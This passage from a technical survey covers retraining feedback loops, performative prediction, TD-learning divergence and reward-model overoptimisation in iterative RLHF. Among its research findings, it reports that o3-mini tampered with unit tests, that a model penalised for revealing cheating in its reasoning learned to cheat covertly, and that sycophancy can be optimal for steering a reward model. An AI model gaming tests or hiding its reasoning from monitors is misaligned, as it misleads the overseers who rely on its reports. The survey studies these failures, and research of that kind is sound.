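Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose a video would earn μ minutes on its own merits, and each predicted minute adds ε minutes through better placement. The developer retrains by least squares and adds a penalty of λ times the squared estimate. The result is

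$$\text{next estimate} = \frac{\mu + \varepsilon \times \text{current estimate}}{1 + \lambda}.$$

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point, $\mu/(1+\lambda-\varepsilon)$, by $\varepsilon/(1+\lambda)$. Depending on that multiplier, the same equation settles, cycles or diverges:

| ε | λ | Multiplier | Estimates after starting from 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | μ, 1.5μ, 1.75μ | settles at 2μ |
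| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | μ, 2.2μ, 3.64μ | grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.67μ, 1.2μ, 1.63μ | settles at 3.3μ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67μ, 0.89μ, 0.96μ | settles at μ |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | μ, 0, μ | cycles for ever |
| −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | μ, −0.2μ, 1.24μ | swings ever more widely |

With ε at 1.2 and no penalty, the estimate passes 180μ after 20 rounds. The equation still has a fixed point at −5μ, but retraining moves the estimate away from it. The point still counts as stable because the definition requires only that retraining leave a model at that point unchanged, not that retraining ever reach it.

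The penalty adds curvature to the loss, which lowers ρ and restores convergence at ε = 1.2, but it also changes the final estimate. At ε = 0.5, where retraining converges without it, the same penalty halves the estimate from 2μ to μ. A heavier penalty of λ = 2 lowers the estimate for ε = 1.2 to 0.56μ, and as λ grows without bound, every estimate approaches zero.

Whether the shift matters depends on what the estimates are used for. Hardt proves that if ε is the same for every video, every limit is the same multiple of its video's μ, so the penalised estimates still rank videos correctly however strong the feedback is. The ranking can be wrong when ε differs between videos. With λ at 0.5, the estimate for a video worth 2 minutes with ε at 0.5 converges to 2, while the estimate for a video worth 1 minute with ε at 1.2 converges to 3.3, so the worse video ranks higher. Anagnostides, Chauhan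 and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that adding enough regularisation to force convergence may eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

Another option is to make smaller updates, which reduce swings but don't prevent runaway growth. Suppose the developer moves only halfway to the retrained estimate each time, with no penalty. At ε = −1.2 the multiplier becomes −0.1, and the estimate quickly settles at 0.45μ, which is also the fixed point of full retraining. At ε = 1.2 the multiplier is still 1.1, so the estimate grows more slowly but without limit. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a single gradient step per release also converges to the stable point if the step is small enough and ε is below a limit somewhat stricter than $c/L$.

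A stable point need not be the best model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature $X$ is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts a probability of $\tfrac12 + \theta X$ for some event. The true probability depends on the prediction. Suppose it is $\tfrac12 + 0.2X + 0.2\,\theta X$. Retraining then follows the equation above, with μ and ε both 0.2, and settles at θ = 0.25. For $X = 1$, the model correctly predicts 75%, and its average squared error is 0.188. But θ = ⅓ has a lower error of 0.183. It predicts 83% when the true figure is 77%, but releasing it moves the true probability further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. A model can therefore achieve low loss on the data it induces by changing outcomes rather than predicting them accurately, which a developer may not want. Stable and optimal points are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model.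 Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable point lies within $2\varepsilon K/c$ of every optimal one, where $K$ is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by a distance of 1.

### Stronger feedback

Real data rarely depend entirely on the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) let a share $a$ of the data come from a source that the model does not affect, and show that the multiplier falls to $(1-a)\varepsilon L/c$. In the video example with a feedback of 1.2, the estimates stop diverging once more than a sixth of the data comes from viewers who never see the platform's ranking. If half does, the estimate settles at 2.5μ. Unlike the penalty, this remedy does not pull estimates towards zero, and for this video it brings them closer to μ as the unaffected share grows.

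When the ratio stays above 1, retraining may miss a stable point even though one exists under fairly mild conditions, such as a convex loss, a continuous response and bounded parameters. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that computing a stable point by any method, even approximately, is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The problem becomes this hard when the ratio is only slightly above 1, by an amount proportional to the accuracy required, even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model. They also proved that any method that learns about the response only by retraining needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially in the worst case.

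These are worst-case results for models with many parameters. The stable point in the one-line example can be computed by hand, and the linear case reduces to a system of linear equations when the parameters have no limits. The results rule out a general method, but they don't establish whether the response to a particular system is hard in this way.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by asking for a stable mixture of models instead of one stable model. The developer picks a model from the mixture at random for each use. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the whole mixture gives rise to. They proved that no-regret algorithms, a broad class of learning algorithms, produce such mixtures however the data respond, even with jumps. A no-regret algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, whatever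 data arrive. This guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, so it also holds when a population reacts to the model.

For a convex loss, gradient descent on each new sample is a no-regret algorithm, and the remaining instability shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. For a strongly convex loss, retraining on all past data is also a no-regret algorithm, and the instability shrinks almost as fast as $1/T$.

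Retraining on all past outcomes makes the alternating forecast settle. If the developer starts with a high forecast, the next forecasts are 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and ½, and they approach ½. The outcomes still alternate, but no fixed forecast would predict them better. In the runaway feedback example with ε at 1.2, retraining on all past data slows the growth but doesn't stop it. The estimate is about 17μ after 1,000 rounds and keeps rising.

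That does not contradict the theorem, which requires bounded parameters. If the platform caps its estimate at 10μ, retraining raises the estimate to the cap and keeps it there, because the data would put it at 13μ and the cap is the closest value allowed. The cap is a stable point, although it is ten times what the video would earn on its own merits. Stability guarantees only that a developer has no reason to retrain, which is much weaker than accuracy outside the loop.

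A mixture also requires the developer to keep many versions in use. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that needs fewer releases. The number needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the accuracy required. This is an exponential reduction for small models at high accuracy, but the number is still huge for large models. The paper also proves that averaging the parameters of the models in such a mixture gives a single stable model when ρ is at most 1, but this guarantee does not hold when ρ is above 1.

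### Drift from outside

Preferences, prompts and facts also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. The stable point then moves, and the question becomes how far behind the model falls. Lee and Zrnic proved that one round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most ρ. If that point then moves by at most δ, the distances before and after satisfy

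$$\text{new distance} \le \rho \times \text{old distance} + \delta.$$

Over repeated rounds, the lag caused by drift adds up to $\delta + \rho\delta + \rho^2\delta + \dots$, which never exceeds $\delta/(1-\rho)$. This limit is two rounds' worth of drift when ρ is 0.5 and ten when ρ is 0.9. A model that starts within this distance of the stable point stays within it, and a model that starts further away approaches it. Drift from outside therefore need not cause divergence, however long it lasts. The total loss still grows, and Lee and Zrnic bound it by a constant times the initial distance plus the total distance the stable point has moved.

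Feedback worsens the effect of outside drift because it both slows the learner and moves the stable point further. In the video example without a penalty, the stable point is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, so each unit of change in μ moves it by $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. The learner's slowness multiplies this by the same factor again to give the gap between the estimate and the stable point. If μ rises by one minute per round, the estimate trails its stable point by four minutes at ε = 0.5 and by 100 minutes at ε = 0.9. Neither case diverges, but a developer might have trouble telling the second one from a failure.

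Data from an outside source that the model does not influence stabilise retraining only if they are reasonably steady themselves. Lee and Zrnic ran a simulation using the credit records of 30,000 people, with one group of applicants that adjusts its features to get a better score and another that does not respond to the model. When the unresponsive group stayed the same, keeping its share of the data high reduced the total excess loss. When that group changed at random every round, the order reversed, and letting its share fade quickly gave the lowest loss.

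The strength of the feedback may also change over time. Hardt proved for the least-squares case that if the multiplier stays below some fixed number less than 1 in every round, two runs with different starting models converge to the same path, even if the environment never settles. In an environment that repeats every few rounds, such as one with seasons, that path is a cycle, so a model that keeps cycling is not necessarily unstable.

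It is hard to distinguish feedback from outside drift by looking only at the models. With constant feedback and no outside drift, the ratio of successive changes in the estimate gives ε exactly after two rounds of retraining. If the environment also drifts, the ratio reflects both effects. For example, successive changes of 1, 1.2 and 1.44 could come from feedback of ε = 1.2 or from an environment whose drift is accelerating.

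### Giving recent preferences more weight

The two kinds of drift call for opposite treatment of old data. Keeping all of it damped the alternating forecast, but if people's preferences have changed for outside reasons, old comparisons pull the model towards outdated preferences. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) addresses outside drift by modifying direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective so that $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. The term with $Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for both responses.

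Their version, non-stationary DPO, weights each comparison by its age. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, judged at time $t_i$, the training loss at time $T$ is

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight every 13 to 14 time steps, and even a very long history carries only as much total weight as 20 steps of fresh data. A lower γ follows changes faster but relies on fewer comparisons, which makes the estimate noisier.

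Son and colleagues choose γ from a drift budget $B$, an upper limit on the total distance that the ideal policy's parameters move over the whole period. For $n$ comparisons and $d$ parameters, they set $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B/(dT)}$ and prove that the shortfall in reward is at most of the order of

$$d \, \sqrt{B} \; n^{-1/4},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Comparable methods for unchanging preferences achieve $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound thus takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four. The theorem assumes a fairly even flow of comparisons, so $n$ grows in step with time. If preferences keep moving at a constant speed, $B$ grows at the same rate as $n$, and the bound grows too. It is useful for preferences that change by a limited amount, or ever more slowly, and uninformative about perpetual drift. The theorem also covers only policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed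 set of features, and it requires the reference policy to cover all of those features, so the coverage problem from the previous section remains.

In a small synthetic test, preferences stayed fixed for 33 time steps, rotated gradually to a new direction over the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. The formula for γ gives about 0.94 for this test. Values of γ from 0.5 to 0.9 all reached similar final accuracy and clearly beat ordinary DPO. Discarding all old comparisons eventually worked about as well but took more training steps.

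The language-model tests used Llama-2-7b-chat and 100 simulated time steps. In one, the preferred answers to questions on global issues moved gradually from typical American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final preferences on new questions more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the date to the prompt made no meaningful difference. In another test, Son and colleagues labelled 10,000 pairs, using one reward model before a change point and a different one after it. Non-stationary DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO reached about 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. This makes sense, because after a switch at step 81, four-fifths of the data still reflect the old preferences, which ordinary DPO therefore learns. The two methods performed about equally when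 there was no drift or when the switch affected 70% of the labels or fewer.

These results support weighting data by age, but the test conditions were favourable. Every comparison had a reliable date, and in one set of tests γ depended on the change point, which a developer would not normally know. Accuracy here means predicting which of two stored responses the new preferences favour; the tests did not measure the quality of the policy's own responses. The drift was also independent of the policy. If the policy had caused the drift, weighting recent data more heavily would have brought training closer to plain retraining, which can cycle.

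### Divergence in value learning

Reinforcement learning can also diverge when the reward is correct and the environment is fixed. This can happen when an algorithm learns the value of a state, the total future reward expected from it, by using its own estimates as training targets, which is called bootstrapping. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this. After a step from one state to the next, it moves the estimate for the earlier state towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the later state.

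A standard classroom example, which Hanna uses in a lecture at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has two states that share a single weight $w$. The estimated value of state A is $w$ and that of state B is $2w$. Let every reward be zero, let A always lead to B, and let B end the episode. Both true values are then zero, so $w$ should shrink to zero. With a discount of 0.99, the target for A is $0.99 \times 2w = 1.98w$. An update at A raises $w$ to bring the estimate closer to the target, but this raises the target by almost twice as much. An update at B compares $2w$ with the true ending value of zero and pulls $w$ down. If a share $p$ of updates falls on A, the average change is

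$$\text{step size} \times w \times \big[0.98\,p - 4(1-p)\big].$$

This has the same sign as $w$ once $p$ exceeds $4/4.98$, or about 80%, and with small steps $w$ then grows without limit. Sampling from the actual episodes visits A and B equally often, so $p$ is 50% and $w$ shrinks to zero as it should. Samples from a stored dataset or another policy could be much more lopsided. If every update falls on A, with $w$ starting at 10 and a step size of 0.1, $w$ reaches about 115,000 after 100 updates.

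When the estimates are linear in the weights, as they are here, divergence requires shared parameters, bootstrapping and updates on a mix of states that differs from the policy's own, a combination researchers call the deadly triad. Removing any one of the three prevents divergence in this example. If each state had its own weight, updates at A could not raise the estimate for B. If the target were the actual total reward, which is always zero here, updates at both states would lower $w$. If the updates followed the policy's own mix of states, those at B would be frequent enough to outweigh those at A.

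Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved the general version in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*. TD learning converges with probability 1 if the estimates are linear in the weights and the samples come from following the policy being evaluated. For any other distribution over states, there is some environment and some linear set of features on which the simplest form of TD learning diverges. Even when the simplest form converges, its estimates may be inaccurate. With a discount of 0.99, the theorem allows an error up to 100 times that of the best estimate the features permit. They also found a nonlinear case that diverges even with samples from the policy, but they considered it somewhat contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks can diverge this way.

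In 1995, Leemon Baird published the best-known example of divergence caused by sampling the wrong mix of states. It has seven states, eight shared weights and no rewards, and the weights could represent the correct values exactly. The policy under evaluation always moves to the same state, but the samples are spread evenly over all seven. Yao (2023) notes in *Baird Counterexample is Solved* that gradient TD, a later family of algorithms, does not diverge on this example but converges very slowly.

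Some methods can cycle but never diverge. Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, proved this for two algorithms, one of which trained the backgammon program TD-Gammon. Their weights may oscillate for ever but must end up within a bounded region. Combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning does not always cause divergence either. Van Hasselt, Doron and Strub (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning And The Deadly Triad*, point to several algorithms that combine all three successfully, and take this as a sign that the theory is incomplete.

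GRPO and REINFORCE avoid this problem because they learn no value function, so they never use one estimate as the training target for another. PPO does learn one, and is exposed to the extent that its targets include the value function's predictions. But PPO generates a fresh batch of responses every few updates, which keeps the mix of states it trains on close to the mix its current policy visits.

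## Theory: whether the convergence conditions hold for language models trained on feedback

Repeated training from feedback adds a step to the retraining loops above, because the new data come from a policy that training has optimised against the last reward model. One round looks like this:

$$r_t \;\to\; \pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_t(x,y)/\beta} \;\to\; \text{preference data on } \pi_t \;\to\; r_{t+1}.$$

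The loop settles if a small change in $r_t$ produces a smaller change in $r_{t+1}$. That depends on how strongly the policy responds to the reward, the preference data to the policy, and the fitted scores to the data.

### How strongly the policy responds to the reward

Under the exact solution with β at 0.084, raising a style's score by 0.05 relative to the alternatives multiplies its odds by $e^{0.05/0.084}$, or about 1.8, so a style that made up half of all responses rises to 64%. A style with share $p$ gains share at a rate of $p(1-p)/\beta$ per unit of relative reward. This rate is at most $1/(4\beta)$, and halving β doubles it.

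Whether a loop settles can therefore depend on the penalty weight β. Suppose the reference policy uses two styles equally often, and raters tire of whichever style they see more. If style A currently has share $p$, the next reward model scores it $0.25 - 0.5p$ above style B. An even split is a fixed point for every β, and near it each round multiplies the deviation by $-1/(8\beta)$. With β at 0.2, the multiplier is −0.63 and the shares settle at an even split. With β at 0.084, it is −1.5 and style A's share eventually swings between about 7% and 93%, although the raters behave the same way in both cases.

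In the ideal case, preferences stay fixed, labels are plentiful for every kind of response, and the reward model can represent the true reward. Every round then produces the same score differences between responses, whatever the policy was, so the loop settles after one round. The policy affects the learned scores when preferences react to it, when labels are scarce, or when the reward model is too simple to fit all responses at once and loses accuracy on other responses by fitting those the policy currently produces.

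### Ties and sudden jumps

Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and a tiny change in reward can change which response that is. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses such jumps for a model that writes one token at a time. The value of an action is the total discounted reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. If no reward changes by more than $\delta$, no value changes by more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Values therefore change smoothly with the reward, but the best action may switch abruptly.

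If two actions tie for the highest value, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make either one the only best action. A policy that always picks one of them may switch entirely to the other. A policy that chooses evenly among $m$ tied actions moves $(m-1)/m$ of its probability to the new best action, which is half for two actions and nine-tenths for ten. To prove this, Xu adds a small amount η to the value of one tied action, then works backwards to a reward function that produces those values and differs from the original by at most $(1+\gamma)\eta$. If the best action's value exceeds the next best by $g$, a reward change smaller than $g(1-\gamma)/2$ cannot change which action is best, so a near-tie makes the policy sensitive to small reward changes but does not cause a true discontinuity.

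Ties are common when a checker gives a reward of 1 to every correct answer, because a careful derivation and a lucky guess with an invented justification then score the same. Xu shows that a small extra reward, such as a bonus for the right format, can select among tied answers. A developer can add such a reward deliberately to influence which answers are selected.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random, removes the jumps. Xu proves that the share of probability that moves in any state is then at most $\delta/(2\alpha(1-\gamma))$, where α is the weight of the bonus. The KL penalty works the same way with β in place of α, and treating a whole response as one action removes the factor $1-\gamma$. With β at 0.084, changing scores by up to 0.05 can then move at most 30% of the probability. The policy now changes continuously with the scores, but more steeply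 as β falls. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, and the first answer's score goes from 0.01 below the second's to 0.01 above it, the first answer's probability rises from 47% to 53% at β = 0.084, but from 0.005% to 99.995% at β = 0.001.

Most of the published cases Xu cites in support do not test this theorem. OpenAI's o3-mini learned to tamper with unit tests, with cheating attempts reaching nearly 80%, when the grader checked only whether the tests passed. Training for reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics from 14% to 28%, while the share of answers that met all the user's constraints fell from 16% to 10%. In a study of RLHF, human evaluators' ratings of performance rose by 9.4 points while true performance fell by 1.8. A simpler explanation for all of these results is that training exploits whatever the reward leaves out. None of them shows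 a small change in reward causing a large change in the policy.

Two further cases do involve a change in reward, but not clearly a small one. Researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed cheating, and it learned to cheat without revealing it. Xu interprets this as a jump but concedes that the size of the reward change is unknown. Another project penalised answers by 0.0003 for each token they were off a target length, which Xu calls a tie-breaker. But an answer 1,000 tokens off its target loses 0.3, when a correct answer earns only 1.

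Xu's own experiment comes closest to testing the theorem in practice. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter multimodal model with separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality, then repeated the training with a slightly modified safety reward model. Results on a range of safety and value benchmarks shifted substantially. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts also had a large effect. But Xu does not quantify the change in the safety scores, and with one trained model per setting, ordinary variation between runs could explain part of the difference. The theorem is sound, but there is little evidence that trained language models jump in this way. Real training also stops after a limited number of noisy steps from a particular starting model, often far from any exact optimum.

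### Conditions for performative reinforcement learning

The general retraining theorem concerned predictors. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to policies that change both the rewards and the transitions of their environment, meaning the probabilities of moving from one state to another. They describe a policy by a vector $d$, whose entry $d(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. In each round the developer maximises total reward minus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|d\|^2$, in the environment that the last policy produced. When $d$ moves by a distance of 1, the rewards change by at most $\varepsilon_r$ and the transitions by at most $\varepsilon_p$. For $S$ states, retraining converges to a stable policy if

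$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

With two states, a discount of 0.9, $\varepsilon_r = 0.01$ and fixed transitions, the theorem requires λ above roughly 6,800. If there are two actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward cannot exceed 10, while the penalty is at least 85,000. The best policy under that objective therefore depends almost not at all on the reward and spreads its visits as evenly as possible.

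This example doesn't need such strong regularisation. With fixed transitions, maximising the objective means choosing the achievable $d$ closest to $r/\lambda$. The achievable vectors form a convex set, and moving two points to their nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them. Policies that start a distance of 1 apart therefore lead to policies at most $\varepsilon_r/\lambda$ apart, so any $\lambda$ above 0.01 ensures convergence. The theorem's threshold is about 680,000 times higher because its proof also covers changing transitions, which alter the set of achievable vectors.

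The formula gives even less guidance for language models. If a state is the text written so far, as in Xu's framework, a 100,000-token vocabulary and 200-token responses give about $10^{1000}$ states. Raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the required λ by another 10,000.

Users also take time to adapt to a new model. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let the environment depend on its own previous state as well as on the current policy. Their bound on λ has the same factor of $(1-\gamma)^4$ in the denominator, and it grows as the environment depends more strongly on its past. If the environment depends only weakly on the policy, keeping each policy in use for several rounds before retraining lowers the required λ. Their new algorithm also pools the data from those rounds, and in simulations it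 converged significantly faster than earlier methods.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires no limit on sensitivity because its solution is a stable mixture of policies rather than a single stable policy. Farina and Perdomo took the same approach to prediction. Their version also covers retraining on finite samples, whereas earlier analyses assumed that each round found the exact best model for the whole population.

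As with predictors, a stable policy need not be the best one. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, a policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\theta$ and action $b$ otherwise. The reward is $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. Always choosing $b$ is stable and gives an expected reward of $\tfrac12$. Choosing $a$ with probability $\tfrac14$ gives $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/8$, because it makes $b$ more rewarding. Retraining does not find this policy, since each round treats the current rewards as fixed.

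Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, look for the optimal policy directly. Their algorithm tries slightly different policies, measures how well each does once the environment has responded, and uses the differences to estimate how to change the policy to improve it. They prove that if regularisation is strong enough relative to the environment's response, any policy that no small change can improve is optimal, and the algorithm approaches such a policy in polynomial time.

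Their formula gives a less extreme figure. For two states that every policy visits equally often, two actions, a discount of 0.9, fixed transitions and rewards that respond linearly to the policy with a sensitivity of 0.01, it requires an entropy weight of about 4.5. This is only loosely comparable with the 6,800 from Mandal and colleagues, because the regulariser and the measure of sensitivity differ. The weight is still large enough that the policy chooses an action worth 1 more than its alternative only 55% of the time. For a language model, each trial policy would also need its own round of human feedback.

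### A game between the policy and the reward model

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses what ordinary training leaves out when it treats the reward model as fixed. It models repeated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader is the policy, whose parameters $\theta$ determine which responses raters will judge. Retraining the reward model, which is the follower, then picks the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ that minimise its loss on those responses. The policy maximises the usual average reward minus a KL penalty, except that the scores come from the reward model that retraining will produce.

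The gradient of this objective is the ordinary policy gradient plus a "parameter-steering" term, which reflects how a change in the policy's responses would change the retrained reward model. PPO and similar methods omit this term. Including it is equivalent to training on the effective reward

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\; I(x,y) \big\rangle, \qquad I(x,y) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\, \ell(x,y).$$

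Here $\ell$ is the reward model's loss on one response, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss. The influence $I(x,y)$ describes how the reward model's parameters would move if retraining gave that response slightly more weight. The vector $\bar g$ describes how moving the parameters would change the average score of the policy's responses. The extra term therefore measures how much producing $y$ more often would raise the policy's average score after retraining.

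This might not improve alignment, since a policy could also raise its future scores by causing the next reward model to score responses too highly. Gauthier and colleagues describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model towards overestimation. The outcome depends on how the reward model is trained. If it fits numerical ratings by least squares, without regularisation, and can add a constant to all its scores, its errors average zero on its training data, which are the policy's own responses. The average score after retraining then equals the average true reward, so following the full gradient improves the true objective. Training on comparisons doesn't guarantee this, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores.

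Gauthier and colleagues define alignment collapse as the failure of ordinary training to reach the equilibrium of this game. The policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting responses either reinforces those errors or corrects them only after the policy has begun exploiting others. This is overoptimisation that survives retraining. The run need not collapse numerically and can converge smoothly, as they prove for a linear reward model.

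In that example, the policy's output is a point $y$, and the true reward is a peak of height 10 around a target. The reward model can only compute a score $w \cdot y$ for some vector of weights $w$, and a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|y\|^2$ replaces the KL penalty. The score minus the penalty is highest at $y = w/\beta$. Retraining changes the length of $w$ but not its direction, so the policy moves along a straight line, passes the point on it with the highest true reward, and stops where the score equals the true reward.

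With β at 0.2 and the peak from their linear simulation, the true reward at the stopping point is only about 5, even if the line passes through the target. A policy trained on the true reward at the same cost would reach almost 10. Yet the reward model makes no error on the policy's current output, the policy is optimal for that reward model, and further retraining changes nothing.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an adjustable amount of the steering term to the objective. Inverting $H$ is impractical for a large model, so they replace it with the identity matrix and use each response's own gradient instead of the average. For a reward model trained by least squares, the correction becomes

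$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. This penalises overrated responses and favours underrated ones, most strongly where a new label would change the score most. The drawback is that it requires the true reward. A "lookahead" version instead uses the change in a response's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered a score, the score was probably too high, so the correction lowers it further.

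### Experiments on alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues first tested a policy that chooses a point in ten dimensions, with a small neural network as its reward model. Each of 4,000 rounds added five labels, and the network trained on the latest 50. Under ordinary training, the policy approached the target and then drifted away, but it converged close to the target with the version of FPO that uses the true reward. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave similar results.

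Two simpler changes also helped. Widening the network's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the problem under ordinary training, and keeping every past label brought the policy near the target. Enlarging the store of recent labels from 1 to 500 did not help consistently. Both improvements fit the earlier analysis of the loop, because a more capable reward model loses less accuracy in one region when it fits another, and a full history reduces the latest policy's influence on the data.

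The language-model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds, with one prompt per round. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers of at most 32 tokens and then trained on the one with the highest score, plus the correction when FPO was used. Only the reward model's last layer was updated, and a frozen copy of the starting model stood in for the human rater. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained policies' answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

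| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO using the rater's preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Lookahead FPO, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |
| FPO using the rater's preferences, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 66% |

The 63% win rate is hard to interpret. That version of FPO used the rater's preferences for all eight candidates, while ordinary training used them only to label the selected answer. The rater also measured an answer's quality by its probability under the frozen starting model, so the correction pulled the policy back towards its starting point. The comparisons did not include the starting model, so part of the gain may come from the policy changing less. The judge's instructions penalised confident errors, which can favour evasive answers. When given a description of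 the United Arab Emirates, the model trained with this version of FPO replied that it had no information about such a country.

Lookahead FPO does not need the rater to choose among candidates, and it correctly estimated whether the reward model was overconfident for 93% of them. But its advantage over ordinary training is small. The reported one-sided p-value of 0.029 would be about 0.06 in a two-sided test, and it reflects variation between questions, not between training runs. The experiment also compares only finished models, so it does not establish that alignment collapse occurred during ordinary training.

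### What a failed condition predicts

The classical retraining theorem and the derivation of the steering term both assume that the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which is generally false for neural networks. Gauthier and colleagues examined 81 checkpoints from a run of their small-network experiment and found that the loss curved downward in at least one direction at every checkpoint.

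The Bradley-Terry loss has a related weakness even as a function of the scores. Its curvature in the gap between two scores is $p(1-p)$, which also determines how informative a comparison is. This curvature is close to zero when nearly all raters agree, so a slight change in their labels can change the fitted gap a lot. Developers also stop training before reaching an exact minimum, and without a penalty the policy's response to reward may not be smooth.

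A loop that violates these conditions isn't guaranteed to converge, but it won't necessarily diverge. Across the same 81 checkpoints, the steering correction computed with the full matrix $H$ and the simplified one pointed in nearly the same direction (average cosine similarity 0.96), although the derivation assumes strong convexity. The wider network in the small experiment has about 69,000 parameters and trains on 50 labels at a time. When it fits those labels exactly, they supply curvature in at most 50 directions, yet the network largely avoided the drift that affected the smaller one.

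Strong convexity in the parameters is not always necessary in theory either. Rank and colleagues cite a proof by Mofakhami and others that performative prediction can converge without it. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments with simulated raters, overoptimisation tended to shrink over successive rounds of training.

Meeting the conditions would not guarantee a good outcome, since the linear example converges smoothly but loses half the achievable reward. To test whether a particular loop amplifies changes, a developer could collect labels on outputs from two slightly different policies, train a reward model on each set of labels, and optimise a new policy against each reward model. If the new policies are further apart than the original two, the loop amplifies differences near the original policies. The test requires two full rounds of training, and sampling noise could hide a small effect.

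## Experiments with simulated raters: old, reweighted and refreshed reward models

Upper bounds and convergence conditions do not show how quickly true reward falls as a policy moves away from the labelled data, or how much new labels help. Finding out requires measuring true reward at many points during training. Paying people to judge fresh responses at every point would be very expensive, so most experiments use a model as the rater.

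### The gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the design that later studies adopted. A large reward model, called the gold reward model, stands in for the human rater. It labels pairs of responses from the starting policy, and a smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels. The policy then trains on the proxy's scores, while the gold model scores the same responses separately. The gold score is the true reward by definition, so the true reward is easy to measure.

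Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and 90,000 of those pairs were available for training proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers optimised the main policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy separately with best-of-N and PPO.

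Both methods produced overoptimisation: gold reward rose, peaked and then fell as the proxy reward kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and measure gold reward from the starting policy's average. The curves that fitted were

$$\text{best-of-N: } d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } d\,(a - b \log d).$$

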